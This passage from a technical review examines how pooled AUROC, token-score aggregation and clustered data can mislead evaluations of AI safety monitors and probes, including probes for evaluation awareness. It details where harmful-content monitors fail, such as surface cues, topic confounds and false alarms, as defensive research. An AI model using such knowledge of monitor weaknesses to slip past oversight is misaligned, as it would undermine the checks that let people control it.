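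To test more directly for false alarms from keywords, He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that placed biological terms in innocent contexts such as crossword clues. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new method was second best on both Llama and Qwen, beating the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss by only 1.5 and 2.7 points of ordinary AUROC, respectively. Performance fell by a similar amount for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, which does not pool token scores, so the aggregation rule cannot fully explain these false alarms. The new method also classified strategy questions about a virus-spreading computer game as real planning, and it still has difficulty with long professional conversations.

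### Training with one rule and scoring with another

A probe's token scores are only as reliable as the positions that influenced its training. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, as mentioned earlier, weights fitted at the last token worked less well when the researchers scored texts by the maximum. The difference was substantial:

| Concept and model | AUROC at the last token | AUROC with the maximum |
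|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 |

Across the six cases, taking the maximum score over all tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 compared with using the last token. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and spreads, and the probe was never fitted to keep scores low there, so one stray high score can set the maximum. Averaging the activations and refitting the weights to those averages came much closer to the last token's AUROC and slightly exceeded it on sentiment, though not significantly. Neither concept is a safety risk, and the experiment did not include a probe trained for the maximum.

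The size of the mismatch matters too. Cunningham et al. train on windows and score with a moving average, apparently without trouble, and one of Google DeepMind's windowed probes did slightly better overall when scored by a maximum. He et al. varied the weight their moving average gave to the newest score, and performance fell steadily as that weight rose from 0.1 to 0.7. They attribute the drop to lost context, but a weight of 0.1 also comes closest to the training windows, since it averages over roughly 19 tokens, compared with about two for a weight of 0.7.

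Maximum pooling did well in a study that used it in both training and scoring. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained detectors to recognise answers with factual errors. The long answers had a median length of about 740 tokens, and counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of the checked names and other entities had no support in a web search. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
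|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| Average of the highest 10% of token scores | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of learned features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.783 | 0.739 |

The detector in the last row uses a small network to compute 256 features for every token, takes the largest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, and combines those values into one score in a final layer. It does not use the highest token score. The detector that pools the highest token scores did worse than the mean, though it also has a different design. Length does not explain the results, because length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.59.

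Fujikawa and Sato's gradient analysis suggests why the maximum can help. If each feature is active on 5% of the tokens, and the token with the highest value also has the largest activations, the gradient for the same weights is at least 20 times as large under the maximum as under the mean, because the mean includes the tokens where the feature is inactive.

In Fujikawa and Sato's tests on short answers, whether the maximum did better than the mean depended on the order of the steps. When they took the maximum of the raw activations and then applied the network, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. When the network computed its features first, the maximum did better in all twelve. But the 256 values can then come from 256 different tokens, so the detector produces no token scores, and Fujikawa and Sato leave locating the errors to future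 work.

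## Overall accuracy that hides failure within groups

Researchers usually build a safety test set by combining several sources, such as a list of harmful requests, a collection of everyday chats and an archive of emails. These sources differ in topic, length and format. If most texts from one source are harmful and most from another are harmless, a monitor can reach a high AUROC by telling the sources apart, even if it cannot tell harmful texts from harmless ones within either source.

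Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes for malicious prompts on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left six sources with only malicious texts, five with only harmless texts, and six with both. The source therefore determines the label for eleven of the 17 sources, and a classifier trained to identify the source from the model's activations was right 96.6% of the time.

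### Splitting the pooled AUROC

In each harmful-harmless pair that AUROC compares, the two texts come either from the same group or from different groups. If λ is the share of pairs from the same group, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 - λ) × between-group AUROC

The within-group AUROC is the share of same-group pairs in the right order, and the between-group AUROC is the corresponding share for all other pairs. A group with h harmful and b harmless texts contributes h × b same-group pairs, so a group with only one kind of text contributes none.

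Suppose source 1 has 900 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and source 2 has 100 harmful and 900 harmless texts. Suppose also that a monitor scores every text in source 1 above every text in source 2, but its AUROC within each source is 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

| Harmful text from | Harmless text from | Pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Source 1 | 90,000 | 40% |
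| Source 2 | Source 2 | 90,000 | 40% |
| Source 1 | Source 2 | 810,000 | 100% |
| Source 2 | Source 1 | 10,000 | 0% |

Here λ is 0.18 and the between-group AUROC is 810,000 / 820,000, or 0.988. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.88.

A rule that ignored the text and scored source 1 as 1 and source 2 as 0 would do slightly better, with a pooled AUROC of 0.90. A second monitor that ordered 80% of pairs correctly, whichever sources they came from, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.80. It would be far better than the first monitor within each source, but the ranking would reverse when the sources were pooled.

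Overall error rates can also hide failure within groups. With a threshold between the two sources' scores, the first monitor catches 90% of all harmful texts and flags 10% of all harmless ones. But it flags every harmless text in source 1 and misses every harmful text in source 2.

Pairs from the same group often contribute very little to pooled AUROC. Based on the source sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, only about 2% of the harmful-harmless pairs in that benchmark come from the same source. A probe that ranked examples perfectly within every source could therefore score just 0.02 higher in pooled AUROC than one that ranked them backwards.

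Pooling can also make a monitor look worse than it is. If each source had 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, a monitor that ranked the texts within each source perfectly, but still scored all of source 1 above all of source 2, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.75. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that the overall figure can look poor even when every group looks good.

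### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, simulated how pooling can inflate AUROC. They generated scores for two sets of cases, each with an AUROC of 0.70. The first set had 20% positive cases and the second had 80%, and they shifted all the scores in the second set upwards. Pooling the two sets raised the AUROC to 0.85. For sets of equal size and a shift large enough to separate them completely, the formula gives almost the same value, 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.64 = 0.86. When the set with the higher scores had fewer positives instead, pooling lowered the AUROC.

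They ran the simulation to explain a puzzle in their own breast-cancer classifier, which they had trained on mammograms from a US hospital and a UK database. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams in the test set and 31.4% of the UK ones, because the UK database was enriched with cancers. The classifier did better on the combined exams than on either country's, which Tsue and colleagues describe as a form of Simpson's paradox. They then retrained it twice, first drawing cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries, and then also leaving out exams done for diagnosis rather than screening:

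| Classifier | Both countries | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Balanced by country | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The combined column ranks the three classifiers in the reverse order of the other two columns. Some of the gaps are small, and the US intervals overlap because the US test set had only 102 cancers. Still, a developer who used only the combined score would have chosen the classifier with the lowest score in each country.

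This is because about 77% of the pairs in the combined test set match a UK exam with cancer to a US exam without it, so a classifier can raise its combined AUROC a great deal by scoring UK exams higher. Calculating from the published figures gives the original classifier a between-country AUROC of about 0.97, compared with a within-country average of 0.86.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

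The groups can also be small and numerous. Several studies have reported that probes on a model's activations can predict whether its answer to a problem will be correct, sometimes from the first four tokens of its reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (September 2026), Bulut asks whether such probes detect how an attempt is going or only how hard the problem is.

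Here each problem is a group and each attempt at it is an item. A predictor that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at it the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no within-problem comparisons.

Bulut first measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 public solutions that the model DeepSeek-R1 had generated for 91,573 problems. The predictor for each attempt was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. It used neither the reasoning nor the question, and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873, well inside the range reported for probes. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts at each by a Llama model, the same method reached 0.917. This predictor cannot be used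 on a new problem because it requires the results of other attempts, but it shows how high an AUROC can be without any information about the attempt itself.

Bulut then reproduced the closest published result using public data that allowed a comparison within problems. The data held 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 maths problems. A probe that read the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight attempts per problem, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Bulut applied the same probe to all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. The average AUROC within those problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

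The two figures come from different selections of attempts, but the 22 problems contain 94% of all the failures, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. The published counts imply that fewer than 1% of the success-failure pairs in the full data come from the same problem, so even perfect predictions within each problem would barely have changed the pooled figure.

The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed near 0.55 from token 32 onwards. According to Bulut, this happens because the activations still reflect the question at the start of the reasoning, but do so less as the model writes.

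A separate experiment, with a success criterion fixed in advance, tested adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only facts about the problem and the model's identity. AUROC on held-out problems rose from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 runs in the test, the interval for the gain was -0.054 to +0.167, too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

Bulut also looked for information that a probe trained on pooled data might miss. He first subtracted each problem's average activations before training, so that the probe could not learn problem difficulty. This probe performed at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 at token 32. He then trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. For three of them, the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. The highest of these is unlikely to be luck, because no problem's AUROC exceeded 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the labels.

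In two of the three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The signal was real, but the three problems held only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut weighted problems by their number of failures, so an AUROC of about 0.85 in those three and 0.50 in the rest would average 0.51. Like a pooled figure that hides failure in most groups, a within-group average can hide success in a few.

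These probes all predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful, so the result may not apply to safety monitors. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety probe that passes a similar test. It reads the last token of a prompt and predicts whether the response will be unsafe. On a Llama model, its AUROC was 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it did more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On three other models, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Separate language models labeled the responses, and the probe may share some of their mistakes.

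### Checks for a safety test set

A monitor's AUROC means little without the score of a classifier that sees only the text's length or source. In another test by Li and colleagues, which varied the persona in a conversation, probes seemed to beat the comparison method by 0.20. But response length alone reached 0.995 on the Llama model, and the probe beat length on only one of the four model families. In a third test, the item numbers in the prompts were correlated with the labels. Li and colleagues corrected the numbering before obtaining the 0.983.

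Answer length also strongly predicts hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that it often matches or beats more elaborate detectors. For models that describe chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for length alone and 0.858 for length combined with confidence, question type and case type. But among narrowly targeted questions, whose answers are all short, length scored 0.449, where chance is 0.5. Length therefore works much better across question types than within this one.

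A simple word-counting classifier is also worth running as a baseline. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that one usually exceeded 95% accuracy at separating malicious from harmless prompts, while probes exceeded 98%. A strong baseline does not prove that the probes rely on the same cues, so the researchers tested this by making malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. That share fell to 17% or less when the researchers reworded the harmless prompts in a different style.

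Fomin trained each probe on all sources but one and tested it on the one left out. For the Llama model, the pooled AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, and for three other models it fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to source cues, because removing 14 dataset-dependent features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

The 0.912 is itself pooled across sources with very uneven results. With one threshold for all sources, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset and 42.8% in another. It also flagged 17.4% of ordinary emails but only 0.4% of one set of harmless instructions.

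Pairing each harmful text with a harmless one on the same subject is the strictest way to remove topic as a cue. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models write such pairs and reviewed them by hand. For example, one request might be about deploying malware and its partner about analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

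The harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. These rates are higher than the AUROCs because the AUROCs also compare each harmful request with the harmless partners of the other 69, and some topics raise the scores of both requests in a pair. These differences between topics also make it hard to set one threshold for all of them. With thresholds chosen on broad data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless partners. They flagged at most 1.2% of a standard set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, so testing on that set would not have revealed the false alarms on the harmless partners.

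Classifiers based on word frequencies fell further, from about 0.98 to between 0.53 and 0.57, which suggests that the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. Training on matched pairs raised the probes' AUROC to at least 0.98. But it also raised that of the word-frequency classifiers to about 0.95, so the generated pairs may contain their own verbal cues.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) is a useful example of how to report results by length. It divides outputs by length into four equal groups and lists the share of positive cases in each, from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest. In all four groups, its detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 and beat a language-model judge. Among the longest tenth of outputs, its AUROC was 0.865, but with only 31 outputs, the margin of error is too large to tell whether it still beat the judge.

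A safety test needs the same breakdown by source, along with the false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold the operator will use. As Schwarz's pairs show, a monitor can rank texts fairly well within a topic and still flag nearly all of them. AUROC can't be computed within a source that has only one kind of text, and the only fix is to collect the missing kind.

### When group information is legitimate

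Information about groups can be a useful signal rather than a shortcut. Suppose the two sources in the earlier example are two customers, and 90% of the texts from the first are harmful. A reviewer with time for 1,000 of the 2,000 texts would find 900 harmful ones by reading everything from the first customer, and about 500 by choosing at random. The monitor's pooled AUROC of 0.88 reflects a real benefit here, although a record of which customer sent each text would provide the same benefit without the monitor.

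Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, base the choice of measure on how the scores are used. The pooled AUROC is the relevant figure if an operator ranks texts from all groups in one queue, but an operator that only compares texts within a group should average the within-group AUROCs.

A figure pooled across groups holds only for the mix of groups it was computed on. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 239 comparisons between two methods, one was ahead on every task, but in 66 of these the other was ahead when the tasks were pooled in some proportion. The number of reversals depends on how a correct answer is defined. Of 62 reversals found by searching half of the data, only 13 held up in the other half under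 all three definitions they tried.

Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, but Movahhedrad and colleagues caution that this can discard useful information about risk. For example, suppose a monitor ranks each customer's texts perfectly and scores all of the first customer's texts above all of the second's. Converting the scores to ranks within each customer's texts lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.99 to 0.68, because a harmful text in the middle of the first customer's ranking now ties with a harmless one in the middle of the second's.

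Whether an operator should keep the group information depends mainly on whether the groups also differ in live traffic. Tsue and colleagues' UK exams had a high cancer rate because of how the database was assembled, and a screening clinic would not see that rate. If harm were equally common in both customers' texts, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.40 within each source would have a pooled AUROC of 0.45 instead of 0.88. The information also has to be hard to fake. An attacker can easily change a prompt's length or format, but would find it harder to ask for help with a nerve agent without mentioning chemistry.

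Flagging texts based on a real difference between groups can still be unfair to a group's harmless members. In the example, every harmless text from the first customer gets flagged because of that customer's other texts. This matters less in the first stage of a cascade, where Schwarz's probes might be useful because they reliably pick out dangerous subjects. If the probes blocked requests directly, they would turn away most people who work on those subjects legitimately.

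## Statistical models that keep both levels

Breaking results down by source or topic can reveal failures that a pooled AUROC hides, but some groups may contain too few texts to give reliable results. A multilevel regression uses all the data at once and still separates the pattern within texts from the pattern between them.

### One slope for each level

*To center or not to center?* illustrates the idea with typing. A person who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but people who type fast on average tend to be experienced and make fewer. A model of typing mistakes therefore needs two slopes for speed, one for a person's deviation from their own average and one for that average.

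The same can be done for tokens. As before, s is a token's score, x is 1 for a harmful token and 0 for a harmless one, and x̄ⱼ is the harmful share of text j. The regression is

s = a + b × (x - x̄ⱼ) + c × x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + e

The within slope, b, is how many points higher harmful tokens score than harmless ones in the same text. The between slope, c, describes how a text's mean score changes with its share of harmful tokens. The random effect uⱼ raises or lowers every score in text j by the same amount, and e is the part of a single token's score that the other terms don't explain. The software estimates how much u varies between texts, usually assuming it follows a normal distribution.

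For P and Q, the earlier pair in which the more harmful text has the lower mean, b is +1 and c is -3.44. A regression that ignores the grouping into texts gives a single pooled slope of -0.13. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, the pooled slope is an average of b and c, weighted by how much x varies within and between texts. Here about 75% of the variation in x is within the texts and 25% is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.746 × 1 - 0.254 × 3.44 = -0.13.

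Two texts can illustrate this regression but are too few to estimate it. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so we can't tell how uncertain c is or how much u varies. Adding a third text with a harmful share of 0.95 and a mean of 4 would change the between slope from -3.44 to about +2.2.

Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, introduced an equivalent version that uses x itself instead of its deviation from the text's average:

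s = a + b × x + (c - b) × x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + e

The coefficient on x̄ⱼ is now the contextual effect, which is -4.44 in P and Q. It compares tokens that are equally harmful but come from texts with different harmful shares. If it is zero, Firebaugh's condition holds and the slope among tokens also applies to text means. An operator with labelled tokens from enough texts can test the condition by testing whether this coefficient is zero.

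Many researchers include a random effect for each group but leave out x̄ⱼ. This forces b and c to be equal, so the estimated slope is again a blend of the two. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2018) gives each slope's weight as 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Suppose b is 1 with a standard error of 0.02, and c is -3.44 with a standard error of 0.5. The weights are 2,500 and 4, so the blended slope is 0.99. This slope looks like strong evidence for the probe, although the mean ranks the more harmful texts lower.

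A fixed-effects regression gives every text its own constant. It estimates b correctly but cannot estimate c, which an operator needs to rank whole texts.

Anything that stays the same throughout a text, such as its topic, can bias the slope c but not the slope b. Adding topic to the regression would reduce this bias, but only for topics that the researcher has recorded.

Opposite slopes occur in real data too. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) analysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles, with the logarithm of the time taken as the outcome and success as x. On the same puzzle, successful attempts typically took about 27% longer than failed ones (a slope of +0.24), partly because some people gave up early. Between puzzles the slope was -0.54, since easier puzzles take less time and more people solve them. When all attempts are pooled, the two slopes nearly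 cancel, and successful attempts are only about 8% longer.

Even a within slope can change sign depending on whose attempts the regression includes, as Wang found on a test of relational reasoning. In a regression on language models alone, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones (+0.31), but the models' slope was -0.50 when the regression also included people. The joint regression estimates one difficulty for each question, mostly from the far more numerous human attempts, so it compares the models against a different standard. Each model made only five to eight errors, too few to settle which sign is right.

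### Slopes that differ between groups

In the regression so far, harm raises token scores by the same amount in every text. A random slope lets that amount vary by replacing b with b + vⱼ, where vⱼ is text j's departure from the average slope. If the average slope b is 1 and the slopes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, harmful tokens score lower than harmless ones in about 16% of texts.

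Bell and colleagues simulated data in which slopes varied and found that regressions without random slopes gave standard errors that were too small. If slopes vary across 50 texts with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average slope cannot fall below 1/√50, or about 0.14, however many tokens each text has.

The groups can also be tasks or language models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied agents that can spend extra computation on a decision by trying out several actions first. Developers often trigger this when token entropy is high, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The researchers correlated entropy with the benefit of the extra computation in six environments:

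| Environment | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need evidence) | -0.327 | +0.184 | -0.346 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | -0.119 | -0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.317 | -0.024 | -0.249 |
| TWExpress (text games) | -0.290 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plancraft (crafting tasks) | -0.016 | 0.000 | -0.176 |

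Of these 18 correlations, six are significantly positive and seven are significantly negative. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so many significant results in both directions. The correlations have a standard deviation of 0.24 but average -0.001, so entropy would look useless from the average alone. It can help in most of these settings, but only if the developer knows whether the correlation is positive or negative in each one.

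Li and colleagues trained a separate rule for each combination of environment and model instead of fitting a random-slope regression. This approach needs more data per combination but makes no assumption about how the slopes vary. To measure how much a wrong sign hurts performance, they reversed the sign of every weight in the trained rules for Qwen3. Success on fact checking fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, below the 37.0% that the agent achieved without any extra computation.

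Their explanation is that entropy has two sources. Sometimes the agent has several good options, and trying them out helps. At other times it lacks the information it needs, and more computation makes things worse. If the slope is +β in the first kind of situation and -α in the second, and a share p of situations are of the second kind, the overall correlation is roughly

β - (α + β) × p

With α and β both 0.4, it is +0.16 when p is 0.3 and -0.16 when p is 0.7. The two groups have opposite trends, so this sign change is not strictly Simpson's paradox, although Li and colleagues call it that.

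An experiment on HotpotQA supports only half of this explanation, so the cause of the sign changes is less well established than the changes themselves. Giving the agent the correct evidence raised the correlation from -0.041 to +0.311, as predicted. But restricting the evidence, which should have lowered the correlation, raised it to +0.119. The starting value of -0.041 is also far from the -0.327 in the table for the same model.

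### How much information 100,000 tokens contain

Tokens from the same text are not independent observations, so a regression or significance test that treats them as independent will make the results look more precise than they are.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the problem. It is the share of the variance in token scores that lies between texts. If every text has m tokens, the effective sample size for estimating the average score is

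number of tokens / (1 + (m - 1) × ρ)

With 500 texts of 200 tokens each and ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. The 100,000 tokens carry about as much information as 1,650 independent ones, and the true standard error is √60.7, or 7.8, times the one calculated by assuming that tokens are independent. Doubling the number of texts would double the effective sample size, while doubling the length of every text would add only about ten to it.

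The figure of 1,650 applies only to the average token score. A false-alarm rate counts whole texts, so it is estimated from at most 500 observations. The within slope b can be more precise than the formula suggests, because comparing tokens in the same text removes whatever those tokens have in common. Neighbouring tokens may still be correlated, as in the hallucination monitor whose scores stayed correlated for about 22 tokens.

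Resampling by text, also called the cluster bootstrap, gives honest intervals without a formula for each statistic:

1. Draw 500 texts at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every token of each text drawn.
3. Recalculate the statistic, which can be an AUROC, a slope or the difference between two monitors.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

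The researcher should score both monitors on the same draw each time, so that differences in text difficulty largely cancel. If many texts come from one template or one customer, the researcher should draw templates or customers instead of individual texts, because texts that share an origin are not independent.

The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. With only P and Q, half of all draws contain the same text twice. In those draws, the gap between harmful and harmless tokens is +1 and the between slope cannot be computed. In the rest, the gap is -0.13. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found this kind of instability in practice. As the amount of data changed, cluster-bootstrap estimates of the effect of reasoning on agents' performance moved four times as much as those from a hierarchical Bayesian regression.

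Regressions achieve that stability through assumptions, which can also make their intervals too narrow. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a regression with a random effect for each test item gave a narrower interval than a method that only allowed for clustering. The paper attributes this partly to the assumed distribution of the random effects and partly to an approximation that understates extreme values. Running both methods is an easy check, and if the intervals differ greatly, that is a reason to trust the wider one.

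### Generalizability theory

Texts are only one source of variation. A researcher who tests a monitor also chooses a prompt wording, a set of examples and a way to process activations, and another researcher could reasonably choose differently. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice. In its terminology, the thing under study, such as a language model, is the object of measurement, and each kind of choice is a facet.

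Suppose a researcher tests monitors A and B with two prompt wordings. If the second wording lowers both scores by 0.1, that shift is a main effect of wording, and the ranking stays the same. But if A scores 0.9 with the first wording and 0.7 with the second, while B scores 0.7 and then 0.9, both average 0.8 and the ranking depends only on the wording. This change in ranking is an interaction between wording and monitor, and it makes comparisons between monitors unreliable.

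The generalizability coefficient measures how well a ranking would hold up under other choices:

coefficient = V / (V + error)

V is the variance between the objects of measurement, and the error includes every component that can change their order. A coefficient near 1 means that other wordings would give much the same ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the error must also include main effects when the question is whether a score exceeds a fixed level. The tutorial also warns that repeating a test with one prompt and one model shows only how stable that combination is.

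### Evaluation awareness under 36 framings

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness. Two earlier studies had correlated such probes' scores with model size, and one found a positive correlation and the other a negative one. In the usual method, researchers write one set of prompts that announce an evaluation and another that describe ordinary use, then take the difference between the two sets' average activations. They use the resulting direction to score 400 other prompts, each labelled as a test or real use, and report the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across all layers.

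That figure does not reflect the direction of the error, so an AUROC of 0.3, like the one Heidari and colleagues found in Nemotron3-49B, would count the same as 0.7.

Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 framings of the same task text. His main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ran from -0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Three of the framings shared one description of an evaluation, a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differed only in the description of ordinary use:

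| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | -0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | -0.82 |

The wide range of correlations is limited evidence, because noise would also produce a wide range. With four points of random, normally distributed noise, every correlation from -1 to 1 is equally likely, and 36 independent draws would typically run from about -0.95 to +0.95. The stronger evidence is that the slopes repeat across different prompts. Noël split the 400 scoring prompts in half 20 times and calculated each framing's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of prompts.

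Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores belonged to the language model. With one framing and one sample of scoring prompts, as in current practice, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. With k framings and n samples of scoring prompts, it is

V / (V + F/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

where F is the interaction between framing and language model, I is the interaction between scoring prompts and language model, and R is the remainder. If V is 1, the reported results imply that F is roughly 47 and I about 3.5. Unlimited scoring prompts would therefore raise the coefficient only to 1 / (1 + 47), or 0.02. Unlimited framings, with the four samples that Noël used, would raise it to about 0.54. A researcher with time for more work should write more framings before collecting more test items.

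Noël calculates that about nine framings would give a coefficient of 0.80, a conventional standard, if the models differed as much as the published scores imply. With the much smaller differences he measured, no number of framings would reach 0.80 unless the researcher also scored more prompts.

Processing choices that published descriptions leave out mattered even more than the framing. These include which layers to search, whether to cut long prompts, how to encode line breaks, and whether to drop the start-of-text marker and blank tokens before averaging. Noël ran 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component, including the interaction between framing and model. During the project, a difference in line breaks alone reversed the sign of a headline result. Most of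 these choices come before the pooling step, so two teams can report the same aggregation rule and still average different tokens.

The aggregation rule does not explain the disagreement between framings. Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37 when Noël averaged activations over the prompt and 0.35 when he used only the last token. Directions built from the same framing but different items had cosines of 0.98 or more under both rules.

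The scoring prompts also had a weakness, because a classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël scrambled the labels that give a direction its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of one study's published scores. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects awareness of a test. The other study, of 15 models, had found a correlation of +0.600 with model size, however, and this dropped only to +0.561 after the one correction that Noël could apply.

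Four models from one family are a small basis for claims about differences between models. Noël repeated the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Both signs appeared again, but the model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and the coefficient rose to 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. The general pattern held, but the 0.8% figure is specific to Qwen2.5. Noël also designed the 36 framings himself, and a sample of prompts that researchers use might vary less. The study tests a way of measuring awareness and does not establish whether models are aware of being tested.

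Noël reports no interval for the coefficient, and such intervals can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five language models on a mix of safety benchmarks and found a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. The paper reasonably concludes that its data cannot support using one combined safety index to decide which models to deploy.

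### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The same methods are spreading to other AI tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the randomness of repeated runs from differences between tasks. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines how far a model's ordering of outcomes changes with the test used to measure it. It divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction variance and the model's variance. A value near 1 means the result describes a pairing of model and test. The equivalent ratio for Noël's framings is 47 / 48, or 0.98.

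The most general tool comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, fit Bayesian regressions with levels for questions, subjects and language models. These regressions use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the group is small. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 - w) × overall rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

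Here τ² is the variance between groups, σ² is the variance of single results, and n is the number of results in the group. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks overall, catch rates vary between sources with a standard deviation of 0.1, and σ² is 0.16. If it catches 4 of 10 attacks from one source, the estimated catch rate for that source is 65%. If it catches 400 of 1,000, the estimate is 41%.

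Partial pooling keeps an operator from overreacting to a few unlucky results, but it can also make a real problem look smaller. If those ten attacks use a new technique, the average over older attacks may be a poor guide to them. An operator should also look at the raw counts.

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the method's effect with a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, while their regression puts overall performance about midway between the two subjects' scores. They present the pooled figure as an overestimate, but the two figures measure different things, and 78% would be right for a user whose tasks had the same mix as the test.

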